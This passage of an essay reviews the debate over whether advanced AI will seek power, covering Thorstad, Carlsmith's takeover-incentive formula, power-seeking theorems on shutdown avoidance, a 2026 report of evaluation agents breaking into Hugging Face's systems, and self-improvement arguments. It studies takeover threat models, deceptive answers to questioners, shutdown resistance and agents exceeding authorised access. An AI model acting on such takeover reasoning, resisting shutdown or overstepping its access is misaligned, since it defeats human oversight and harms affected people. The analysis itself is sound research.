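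Rapid swamping is also less exotic than it sounds, since it requires only a limited concern for people and a goal that the AI can always advance further with more resources, not an obsession. Suppose an AI values each additional unit of something equally, and regards the disempowerment of humanity as a loss equal to a billion units. If taking over would yield a trillion units, the gain is a thousand times the loss, even though the AI cares about humanity a great deal by everyday standards. Thorstad can reply that a well-trained AI wouldn't treat its goal as open-ended or be willing to trade away human freedom for enough of something else. That may be true, but it is a prediction about training, and it needs evidence just as his opponents' prediction does.

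### GPT-4o's answers

Thorstad supports his argument with a small test of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best available. He asked it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours to speed up the research, it answered no, because its goal would be to end suffering and save lives, not to cause unnecessary harm. He also asked about collecting keys without opening chests, which GPT-4o described as an inefficient strategy.

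The answers are good evidence against the old fear that an AI will take instructions literally and miss what the speaker obviously meant. Russell's story is most convincing if the AI makes this mistake. GPT-4o didn't make it, so at least some AI systems can interpret a badly phrased goal as people intend. The test is also a reason to doubt that developers must spell out every human value by hand.

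The answers are nearly worthless as evidence about what a powerful system would do. A model that would infect everyone would have a strong reason to deny it, as Thorstad observes about systems that want to disempower humanity. Suppose a well-aligned model would give the reassuring answer 99 percent of the time and a deceptive one 97 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1.02, so someone who thought the model had a 50 percent chance of being safe should raise that to 50.5 percent. GPT-4o is probably not deceptive in this way, but Thorstad wants to draw a conclusion about much more capable systems, for which the possibility of deception is the central concern.

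A further problem with GPT-4o's answer about keys is that an agent that hoards them could give the same answer. GPT-4o rejected hoarding because the game gives points for opened chests and not for keys, which explains why hoarding is a poor way to win. But the agent in the experiment had learned to pursue keys, and such an agent could give this explanation and go on collecting them, just as people can know what their employer wants and still do something else. One can therefore worry about misgeneralisation while accepting that the system understands its instructions.

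A better test would put a model where it can act, make a forbidden shortcut useful, and record what it does instead of asking for its opinion. More answers to Thorstad's questions, which he invites readers to try on their preferred model, would add little.

### Carlsmith's reply and revised framework

Carlsmith has accepted much of the criticism. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), he observes that arguments for AI risk tend to jump from abstract properties such as goal-directedness to the conclusion that taking over the world is the rational strategy. He says his own report is "somewhat guilty" of this, and in a footnote he credits Thorstad, Gallow, Garfinkel and others with pushing back earlier for similar reasons.

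In a comment under the essay, a reader quoted Thorstad and Gallow and accused the 2021 report of ignoring the costs and benefits of a takeover from the AI's point of view. Carlsmith denied this and pointed to a passage about controlling an AI's options and incentives. If he hires a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself, he pays Bob for the work, doesn't give him access to the company's bank account, and relies on the law to deter theft. The reader withdrew the accusation and apologised. But Carlsmith acknowledged that the discussion of instrumental convergence is one of the weakest parts of the report.

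Carlsmith did not give up the thesis. Human behaviour seems to him compatible with it, because people do seek power when doing so takes little effort. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would take a short walk to collect a cheque for a billion dollars. This answers Gallow better than it answers Thorstad, because collecting the cheque is easy and, unlike the bank robbery, hurts nobody. Carlsmith's further point, that human power-seeking is dangerous enough even when ethics and laws restrain it, is more relevant to Thorstad, since scruples clearly don't stop everyone.

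Carlsmith's framework sets out what must be true before an AI would rationally try to take over the world. Besides the planning and strategic awareness that his report already required, the AI's plans must drive its behaviour, it must stick to them long enough to carry them out, and a takeover must be among the plans it considers. It must also care about outcomes in the world over a period long enough to take power and use it. An AI that must deliver coffee within five minutes has no reason to seize power if doing so would take a year.

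Finally, the incentives must favour a takeover. Carlsmith lists five considerations, and a simplified formula shows how they fit together. The AI should attempt a takeover only if

p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > B

Here p is the AI's estimate of the chance that its best takeover plan succeeds. A is how much it values the world it would then control, and I is how much it minds what it would have to do to get there, such as lying or killing. F is how bad it finds a failed attempt. B is the value of its best option without a takeover. Carlsmith doesn't give this formula or assume that scruples simply subtract from the value of success, but it is enough to show where the older arguments rely on assumptions.

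Those arguments usually imagine an AI so powerful that it could take over easily and in many different ways. Its chance of success is close to 1, so failure hardly matters. With so many routes, it can find one that its scruples don't forbid, so I is close to zero. That leaves the condition A > B, so the AI only has to slightly prefer the world after a takeover. In Bostrom's example, an AI given the task of making at least one paperclip takes over the world to check and recheck that the paperclip exists.

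The conclusion changes quickly once takeover is harder. Suppose the AI is already 99.9 percent sure that its paperclip exists, and controlling the world would make it 99.9999 percent sure. If a failed attempt would destroy the paperclip, it should try only if its chance of success is better than 99.9 percent. But suppose another AI wants as many paperclips as possible and expects a million by working peacefully or a trillion after a takeover. If it has no scruples and values a failed attempt at zero, it should try even with a chance of success slightly above one in a million. Most of the difference comes from the AIs' goals, which is why Carlsmith now thinks an AI's particular motives deserve close attention.

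He also doubts that A must exceed B, even for a very powerful AI. The only way to take over might ruin what the AI wanted to control, as when a flourishing kingdom can be conquered only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. The AI may also have other motives that favour the peaceful option. He agrees with Garfinkel that we can learn little from claims about most possible motivations once developers can select among them. Most ways of arranging car parts do not produce a working car, but this is no reason to expect a particular car to break down.

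Carlsmith says he has no very clean argument that AI systems unable to take over easily will seek power in dangerous ways. Instead, he lists difficulties that become more worrying as takeover becomes easier. Thorstad had said something similar about the 2021 report. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (Carlsmith 2025), Carlsmith expects agency and long-term motives to emerge by default, but says the incentives to seek power depend on how easy takeover is and how well people can control the systems.

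Carlsmith and Thorstad still disagree about systems that could take over easily. Thorstad says he wouldn't rob the bank even if he could get away with it, so a high chance of success doesn't settle the matter for him. According to the older arguments, a clever enough AI will find some route that its scruples don't rule out. An AI with a rule against lying, for example, might mislead people in ways that its own idea of a lie doesn't cover. This is a serious problem for rules about methods, but much less of one for an AI that cares about the result, because every route to disempowering humanity ends with humanity disempowered. In the formula, such concern lowers A whichever route the AI considers. It therefore matters whether training can make an AI care about people keeping control, or only teach it to avoid certain kinds of behaviour.

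In other replies beneath the essay, one commenter argued that even an AI able to win a war against humanity might do better by selling its labour and buying what it wanted, since war is wasteful and risky. Another expected the peaceful option to be worth almost nothing to a misaligned AI, because its values would hardly overlap with ours. If that is right, B is so low that even a poor chance of success could justify an attempt to seize power. The argument from trade is strongest for an AI that can satisfy most of its wants while humans remain in charge.

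In his 2026 paper, Thorstad discusses Carlsmith's original argument and a later book chapter, but not the 2024 framework. He has said that he mostly picks arguments from leading journals and conferences, which may explain the omission. His most careful criticism is therefore of a version that Carlsmith had already qualified.

### Adam Bales's doubts about expected utility

Carlsmith assumes for simplicity that an AI makes decisions using something like expected value, though he says it is far from obvious that it will. Many arguments for Goal Pursuit depend on the same assumption. An agent maximises expected utility if it assigns a value to every outcome, multiplies each value by its probability and chooses the act with the highest total.

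AI Impacts explains in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that, for many utility functions, an agent that maximises expected utility soon has a reason to control anything that could affect the outcome, potentially all the resources in the universe. Suppose one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Both could be satisfied if everything were a red cube, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, they become rivals for it.

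Adam Bales, a philosopher who worked at GPI, questions whether advanced AI will fit this model. Thorstad mentions the challenge in his 2026 paper but leaves it aside, citing Bales's *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025). Bales examines an argument that starts with an agent whose preferences are inconsistent. Such an agent might prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and always pay a penny to swap what it has for something it prefers. A trader can lead it around the circle until it has its original fruit back and three pennies less. An agent that maximises expected utility never loses money this way. According to the argument, advanced AI will presumably avoid such losses, so people should expect it to act as if it maximised expected utility.

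Bales argues that this reasoning fails. One difficulty is that the agent in the example could keep its circular preferences but refuse to trade once it notices the pattern, or its developers could keep it away from traders who would exploit it. An agent can therefore be hard to exploit in the situations it actually meets without having consistent preferences over everything.

Even if an AI maximised expected utility, this would not by itself make it want power. A system that valued only following its operator's instructions at each moment would still maximise expected utility, and might have no use for more resources. Caring about the state of the world, particularly in an open-ended way, is what would lead a system to seek control of everything. So the arguments need a premise about what AI systems care about as well as one about how they choose.

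But the danger doesn't depend on the model being exactly right. Humans are not consistent maximisers, and plenty of them have sought power, some with terrible results. Carlsmith's framework requires only that some part of an AI's motivation concerns outcomes and that its plans affect what it does. Bales's doubts therefore weaken the claim that power-seeking follows from rationality alone, but they give little reassurance about an AI that pursues its goals imperfectly. There is also disagreement about how far future systems will be agents. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes possibilities ranging from catastrophe by default to advanced AI that behaves more like a tool.

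According to Thorstad, another paper by Bales, *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes three notions of disempowerment and argues that many of them could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. For example, an AI might gain a lot of influence over an economy while people could still run their own lives and change course later. This leaves another gap in the argument, because a system might pursue power, and even get it, without permanently destroying humanity's prospects.

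### Agents outside their authorised scope

In 2026, new evidence emerged that Thorstad and Carlsmith had lacked when they began the debate. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that their AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope on real computer systems. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. In an investigation published in August, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation would score them.

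These events illustrate Goal Realization, which hardly anyone doubted. Access to another company's systems was apparently useful for a task unrelated to taking over the world.

They also give some support to Goal Pursuit. Thorstad's bank robbery example shows that agents don't necessarily pursue what would benefit them, but these agents pursued the access and got it. The support is limited because the agents came from a small number of developers, whereas Goal Pursuit is about a wide range of intelligent agents. The 700 agents of similar origin provide far less evidence than 700 independent cases would. They were also being tested on their hacking skills, so breaking into systems was close to what the task called for. Companies and journalists report the occasions when agents exceed their authority, not the far more numerous ones when nothing happens, so the incidents alone don't show how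 common the behaviour is.

The incidents undermine Thorstad's use of GPT-4o more than his distinctions. The agents were much more capable than GPT-4o, and if asked beforehand whether they would break into another company's systems to learn about a test, they would very probably have said no and explained why. If so, a model's ability to explain what is wrong with an act is a poor guide to whether it will refrain from it. Training had presumably given these agents some inhibitions, but these weren't strong enough to stop them in this setting.

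Catastrophic Goal Pursuit remains an open question. METR's account of the motive suggests a limited aim, to learn how an evaluation works, which is very different from wanting permanent control over humanity. An agent can break the rules for a limited aim without having a larger one.

But the absence of an attempt at world domination is not much comfort either, because these agents had almost no chance of succeeding. Under Carlsmith's framework, when p is close to zero, an AI that badly wanted to take over would refrain from trying, just like one that did not, at least if failure would leave it worse off or the peaceful option had some value to it. The agents' restraint is therefore little evidence of whether they wanted to take over.

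Anyone who was very confident that alignment would be easy should still be less confident after these incidents. Suppose such events are ten times as likely if alignment is hard, in Carlsmith's sense, as if it is easy. Someone who began with Thorstad's 0.1 percent credence that it is hard should then move to about 1 percent, and someone who began with Carlsmith's 40 percent should move to 87 percent. The second credence would still be nearly 90 times the first.

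## What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to settle mathematically whether AI systems will seek power. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computers in order to prove a hard theorem. Sceptics reply that such stories project human ambition onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to clarify the dispute by proving a result that doesn't depend on machines having human instincts. The paper appeared in its final form in 2021, and most later theorems build on it. Thorstad says instead that theorists turned to proofs because the informal arguments had failed to persuade.

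### Turner and colleagues' model

A Markov decision process is a simple description of a task. It lists the situations an agent can be in, called states, and the actions available in each. It also gives the probability that an action will lead to each possible next state, which depends only on the current state and the action, not on how the agent got there. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. The agent in the theorems always follows an optimal policy.

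Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure the power of a state, they consider many possible reward functions, work out how well an optimal agent would do from that state under each, and average the results:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can expect from state s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent can no longer affect it. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

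Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave then has a power of 1/2, the average reward. A state from which the agent can move to any one of three such states has a power of 3/4, because the highest of three rewards is 3/4 on average.

These figures depend on which rewards one considers likely. Someone certain that the agent wanted to be off would have to give the shutdown state the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore count rearrangements of the rewards. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions produced by reshuffling its rewards among the states. They say a comparison holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members support it as contradict it. "Most" can therefore mean only half, although they also give conditions under which it means more.

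### Eighteen arrangements out of twenty-four

Consider a robot that can either let people shut it down or stay on. If it stays on, it can settle permanently into sorting mail, watering plants or running a city's power grid. Its reward depends only on which of the four end states it reaches, counting shutdown as one. The rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, so there are 24 possible arrangements.

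| End state | Arrangements in which it is best | Robot's first move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shut down | 6 | Accept shutdown |
| Sorting mail | 6 | Stay on |
| Watering plants | 6 | Stay on |
| Running the power grid | 6 | Stay on |

In 18 of the 24 arrangements, the robot can reach the best end state only by staying on. If the rewards were shuffled at random, it would therefore avoid shutdown with a probability of 75 percent. If staying on led to 999 possible end states and shutdown to one, the probability would be 99.9 percent. The robot doesn't need a fear of death to behave this way, because it stays on only when the goal it has been given requires it, and most of the goals it might have do. This result answers the charge that worries about shutdown rest entirely on projecting human instincts onto machines.

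It doesn't follow that the robot will want power over people. Running the grid is best in only 6 of the 24 arrangements, the same number as being shut down, so the robot avoids the grid in the other 18. Turner and colleagues make a similar point about a robot that could idle in the middle of a room. Their theorem implies that it will tend not to stay in that particular spot, just as it will tend not to stay shut down.

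Controlling the grid would be optimal in most arrangements if it opened up many further possibilities. If it led to 17 of the 20 end states, and the robot could reach those 17 in no other way, the best end state would require controlling the grid in 85 percent of arrangements. This is roughly why Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will accumulate resources at other agents' expense. But they haven't proved it, and they say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others. In one of their own examples, seeking power is suboptimal under most reward functions. This is possible because power is an average, which a few very high values can raise.

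The theorem also doesn't imply that a real robot has a 75 percent chance of resisting shutdown, because designers don't shuffle rewards. Suppose they try to make shutdown the robot's best option, but with probability e they fail and the rewards end up in random order. The chance that the robot avoids shutdown is then 0.75 × e. If e is 1 percent, the chance is 0.75 percent. With far more end states, the 0.75 rises towards 1, but the risk still can't exceed e, and the theorem doesn't help us estimate e. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions in an orbit may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good one, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking.

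### Agents that are not optimal

Real AI systems are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings, such as the reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If every setting that leads to outcome A corresponds to n separate settings that lead to outcomes in B, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. For the robot, n is 3.

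Turner and Tadepalli illustrate retargetability with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player explores a temple. DQN, an early learning algorithm, never finds its way out of the first room, so no choice of reward can make it go elsewhere. Algorithms that explore better are easier to redirect. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that this could eventually produce agents that seek power in the real world.

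A method that responds strongly to its reward function could give the robot any of the 18 arrangements that favour staying on, but it also makes it easier for careful designers to choose one of the 6 that favour shutdown.

Turner and Tadepalli also say that their results don't prove that anyone will build misaligned agents that seek power over the world, and give no cause for concern if an AI is aligned or its decisions are not retargetable. In a footnote, they note that they use "reward function" loosely when they treat it as the agent's goal, citing Turner's argument that reward changes an agent during training without necessarily becoming its goal. Theorems about which reward functions favour staying on therefore don't directly describe what a trained agent will do.

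### A universe divided into regions

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published a different model in 2015. As Thorstad presents it, a superintelligent agent acts in a universe of separate regions and assigns a value to the state of each. It moves resources between regions to maximize the sum of these values. Some regions offer a "cheap lunch", a course of action that returns everything the agent invests and sometimes more.

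Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent indifferent to a region loses nothing by taking a "cheap lunch" there, meaning resources that at least replace those used to extract them. They also prove that the agent prefers to take these resources if they bring enough benefit elsewhere. If the agent does care about the region, but no change there can lower its utility by more than some amount c, it still takes the resources whenever they raise its utility elsewhere by more than c.

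Their example is a universe made of bits. The agent gains a unit of energy by ruining an unspent bit and can use that unit to restore a spent one. It values each region at its number of unspent bits times a weight. Suppose the region where humans live has 10 unspent bits and a weight of 1, while another region has 10 spent bits and a weight of 2. The agent can raise the total value from 10 to 20 by ruining all the bits in the human region and using the energy to restore those in the other. If the human region had a weight of 3, the agent would leave that region's unspent bits alone and ruin bits elsewhere to restore any spent ones in the human region.

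### Thorstad's five challenges

In the GPI working paper, Thorstad raises five challenges to using these theorems in an argument for existential risk:

- Premise shifting: the theorems establish something other than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.
- The wise fool problem: the models make the agent clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to consider good reasons not to.
- Designer neutrality: they assume almost nothing about the people who design the agent.
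- Threat durability: the danger they identify may have an easy technical fix.
- Amorality: the agents have little or no moral understanding or motivation, so better ones might behave differently.

The most serious problem is **premise shifting**. Turner and colleagues' theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Thorstad accepts that resistance to shutdown would make an AI that already sought to disempower humanity harder to stop, but that resistance doesn't explain why an AI would seek to do so. In the model, having power only means being well placed to reach one's goals, which is also useful to an agent that wants to save the whales. An agent that refuses to be switched off has already taken some control away from people, which is a little more than Thorstad allows, but it would take a further argument to show that this leads to permanent human disempowerment.

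Benson-Tilsen and Soares's first two theorems concern agents that are indifferent to a region. Thorstad finds these results unsurprising and gives the example of coffee beans, which he cares little about and grinds up every morning. Another theorem shows that agents that do care about a region may make trade-offs. To cause an existential catastrophe, such an agent would have to face a trade-off large enough to disempower humanity and judge it worthwhile, and the theorem gives no reason to expect this.

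The **wise fool problem** is less convincing against Turner and colleagues. Thorstad objects that they use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, and that this captures only part of human thought. But their model, a Markov decision process, describes a task, and an agent can find the best policy by any kind of reasoning. Thorstad is more convincing when he objects that the model attaches rewards directly to states and often represents shutdown as a single state, which may not be how an intelligent agent thinks about being switched off. The problem is more serious for Benson-Tilsen and Soares, because their agent just adds up values. Philosophers have long studied ways to block terrible trade-offs, such as absolute prohibitions or limits on how much value anything can have, and a superintelligent agent could presumably use them.

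**Designer neutrality** applies to both models. Thorstad says designers could easily give the human region a high weight. But the agent would then highly value the number of unspent bits in that region, which may not be what the people there want. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect human preferences to be complicated and unlike the agent's. Thorstad correctly replies that their theorems don't show this, but the theorems also don't show that a high weight would be safe.

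He asks whether the rearranged rewards that Turner and colleagues count are possibilities for the agent or for its designers. The agent acts on the rewards it has, and its calculation already includes any uncertainty about them. So the count is relevant only if designers could easily have given the agent very different rewards, which needs to be argued.

To test **threat durability**, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move through freely but never leave. Everything it can do there is harmless, like counting sheep. In the robot example, nine dreaming states would outnumber the three the robot can reach by staying on, so the best state would lie in Dreamland in 75 percent of arrangements. If agents would go there, designers could easily fix the problem by adding a Dreamland. But if agents would value the dreaming states similarly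 because they are so alike, then counting states is a poor way to predict what agents will do.

Dreamland is doubtful as a practical proposal, because it would have to offer at least as many options as staying on, yet it would run on a computer that is only a small part of the world outside. It still works as an objection to counting outcomes, because dividing one outcome into nine nearly identical ones shouldn't change what a sensible agent does.

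Thorstad suggests fixing the regional model by having the agent multiply the value of each act by the probability that humans would consider it morally non-catastrophic. This assumes designers can make a superintelligent agent apply such a rule faithfully, and much of the worry about alignment is doubt that they can.

His example about amorality uses the same arithmetic as the robot example. An agent can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. If it values these four outcomes differently, 18 of the 24 rearrangements of its values favour harming her, but nobody would conclude that a decent person will probably do so. The number of bad options therefore doesn't show how tempting they are. Like the bank robbery example, this doesn't show that an AI will be decent. Thorstad likewise objects that the agent in the regional model doesn't recognise why stripping a region of its resources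 might be wrong.

### The 2026 version

By 2026 Thorstad had cut the five challenges to three, keeping premise shifting and threat durability and adding the "motivational inertness of involution". An involution here swaps some pairs of states and leaves the others alone. Thorstad objects that what an agent would do with swapped values matters only if the agent could easily have had those values. Someone raised differently might enjoy robbing old ladies, but most people didn't come close to having such values, and adding blackmail to the list of possible crimes doesn't bring them any closer.

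This version is better. It combines the strongest parts of the points about designers and amorality and drops the wise fool problem. It also leaves out Benson-Tilsen and Soares, whose model Thorstad covers in a longer version available on request.

He says less about Turner and Tadepalli than he should. Their concept of retargetability concerns how far changing the reward changes the outcome, so it bears directly on whether an agent could easily have had other values. In the working paper, he quotes a passage that they themselves label speculation and replies that it needs a separate argument. In the 2026 paper, he only lists theirs among the follow-up theorems.

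### Gallow's random desires

Gallow asks what an ideally rational agent would choose if its desires were random. He assumes that every outcome is equally likely to be attractive and that knowing how much the agent likes some outcomes reveals nothing about how much it likes the others. The agent is then equally likely to prefer either of any two plans.

The bias towards leaving less to chance appears only when there are more than two options, and it can be small. In his illustration with three acts, the most predictable has a 38 percent chance of being best and the least predictable has a 29 percent chance. The agent also tends to choose acts that give it more choices later. If it can take a prize today or wait for one of many others, it will probably wait, because only one of its possible plans involves taking today's prize.

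Gallow's result fits the robot example. The robot has four plans, and if each is equally likely to be best, three of the four begin with staying on. But Gallow denies that a bias towards more choices is a bias towards survival or power. An agent might have to choose between a safe option that ends the game and Russian roulette, which lets it choose again if it survives. It will tend to play roulette, because more plans begin that way. He also doubts that killing humans would leave an agent with more choices, since other agents tend to force it to make decisions.

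Sharadin is similarly sceptical in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, but for a different reason. Bostrom's argument depends on an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal, and Sharadin argues that neither of the main philosophical accounts supports its alarming conclusion.

A commenter on Gallow's draft objected that his models leave out the actions that matter, such as acquiring resources or better technology for later use. The commenter proposed a simulated world with a million time steps, in which an agent could first build up its capabilities and then use them, and expected most random goals to favour doing so. Gallow replied that he wanted results that hold for every decision, not for one model. He saw two opposing biases in the commenter's world. More plans would begin by gaining power, but those plans would be less predictable, and he had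 no idea which bias would be stronger.

The commenter has a point. Suppose 1,000 plans begin with gathering resources and 10 do not. In any pair of plans, each can be equally likely to beat the other. But if all 1,010 are equally likely to be best, the agent has a 99 percent chance of starting by gathering resources. Gallow's result about pairs of plans is therefore no evidence against resource-gathering. The question stays open only because of his additional point about predictability.

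Another commenter thought that an agent's liking for one world would tell us something about its liking for a similar one. This objection also affects Turner and colleagues' counts, since a reshuffle can give opposite rewards to two nearly identical states. An AI that likes paperclips in one world will presumably like them in a world where a single leaf has moved. Suppose staying on leads to 999 end states that are all slightly different ways of sorting mail. A robot that would rather be off than sort mail will probably dislike all 999, so its choice is closer to one against one than to 999 against one.

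## The argument against runaway self-improvement

An AI that wanted to disempower humanity would also need the ability to do it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed a well-known argument that AI systems will gain that ability by improving themselves faster and faster. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect self-improvement to accelerate in this way.

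He takes the classic statement of the idea from the mathematician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers added the proportionality thesis, the premise that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system can build one that is 10 percent more intelligent, the 73rd successor will be more than a thousand times as intelligent as the first system.

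In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculates the speed at which a system's intelligence grows by dividing the design effort going into it by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence. In his model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is coherent and that machines may come close to human levels of it. He disputes only the assumptions about how their intelligence would grow through self-improvement. The abstract of his 2022 working paper for GPI called these assumptions "implausible", and the version in *Philosophical Studies* calls them "undersupported". In the published paper, Thorstad still treats the hypothesis of runaway growth as implausible from the outset and writes that its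 falsity should be uncontroversial, although the new wording could suggest that he now objects only that the probability lacks support, rather than that it is too high.

One reason to start with a low estimate is that rapid growth often stops. A famous model from 1960 implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

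### When improvement accelerates and when it fades

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when each improvement speeds up later ones enough for progress to accelerate. They start with algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a system of a given ability. The important quantity is the elasticity E, the percentage by which yearly progress rises when A rises by 1 percent and the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stay fixed.

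If E is constant, A grows at a speed proportional to A^E, and each doubling takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 12 × 2^(1−E) months.

| Doubling | E = 0.5 | E = 1 | E = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 17 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| 3rd | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
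| 4th | 34 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |
| 5th | 48 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| All of the first ten | 75 years | 10 years | 3.3 years |

With E at 1.5, the doublings come faster and faster, and A would become infinite after about 41 months. In reality something would stop the growth first, but A could increase enormously before then. With E at 0.5, A keeps rising, but more and more slowly. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) describes a sharper slowdown, in which each improvement is half the size of the last. Intelligence then goes from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and never reaches 2 however many times the system improves itself.

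Good's argument shows only that better machines speed up machine design, which puts E above zero, but an explosion requires E above 1. Chalmers's thesis, applied to intelligence, puts E at exactly 1 if every generation takes equally long to build. Bostrom makes the much stronger assumption that as a system becomes more intelligent, it applies more effort to improving its own design and each further unit of intelligence is easier to gain, which pushes E towards 2.

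E combines the direct effect of past progress on further progress with the help that more capable AI gives to research. Thorstad's objections are reasons to think both are small.

### Good ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Spending on agricultural research in rich countries rose by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. The pattern may be general. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites an estimate that research productivity across the economy halves about every 13 years.

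Thorstad's most relevant example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed for each doubling rose 18-fold. He says AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because easy discoveries become scarce no matter who is looking for them.

That is right, but AI systems would also supply the effort. As *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out, progress can speed up even while each improvement takes more work, if the capacity for work grows faster. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, so each doubling took about 14 percent more effort than the last. If every doubling had raised the available research effort by more than 14 percent, chip progress would have accelerated despite the 18-fold fall in productivity. Thorstad's example therefore doesn't rule out an explosion.

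AI algorithms may be a better example for him. Cunningham and colleagues take algorithmic efficiency and research effort to have both tripled each year, so each doubling of efficiency took about twice as much effort as the one before. A self-improving system would have to double its research effort with every doubling of its efficiency to keep improving at the same pace. These figures are rough, since published estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold, but if they are about right, diminishing returns are a serious obstacle.

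Defenders of the hypothesis often accept that self-improvement yields diminishing returns. Even *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to Walsh, quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's view that diminishing returns set in quickly after an initial phase of large improvements.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

The slowest part of a process limits how fast the whole can run. If a tenth of an algorithm's work can't be sped up, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times as fast. Thorstad expects some part of AI development, such as mining materials, building factories or generating power, to be hard to speed up. He first says that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth, but in his summary he says it would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. His argument supports the weaker claim, that growth would slow. Research that became ten times as fast and then got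 no faster would still compress a decade of progress into a year, though it would not be an explosion.

Anthropic has already met such a bottleneck. Human review became the constraint as its model Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). This constraint could be temporary if AI takes over the reviewing too.

Computing power might be harder to get around. Researchers test new ideas by training models, which takes computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025) explain in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that self-improvement would fizzle if extra AI labour is of little use without more computing power for these experiments. They tried to estimate whether this is so, but their results were inconclusive.

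The physical limits Thorstad cites mostly concern chips. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, denser circuits overheat, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These are good reasons to expect hardware to improve more slowly, but they are less relevant to software. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700. This growth must end somewhere too, but it could end near human ability or far above it.

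There is also evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones. If new algorithms help only when computing power increases, a system improving its own software on a fixed stock of chips would eventually stall, so physical limits on computing power would also limit software progress.

### Slow growth in performance

Thorstad's last objection is that performance has grown much more slowly than the resources used to improve it. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which computing power rose exponentially while performance rose only linearly. Transistor counts grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

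But whether growth is linear or exponential depends on the unit. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 in a game. A program that gains 400 points every few years improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold each time.

Self-improvement depends on how much research a given gain in ability makes possible, however one measures ability. If every 400-point rise in some rating doubled the speed of research, linear growth in the rating would be enough for runaway self-improvement. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he asks defenders to define intelligence. If someone claims that a machine is a thousand times as intelligent as a person without specifying the unit, we learn little about what it could do.

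### The arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom

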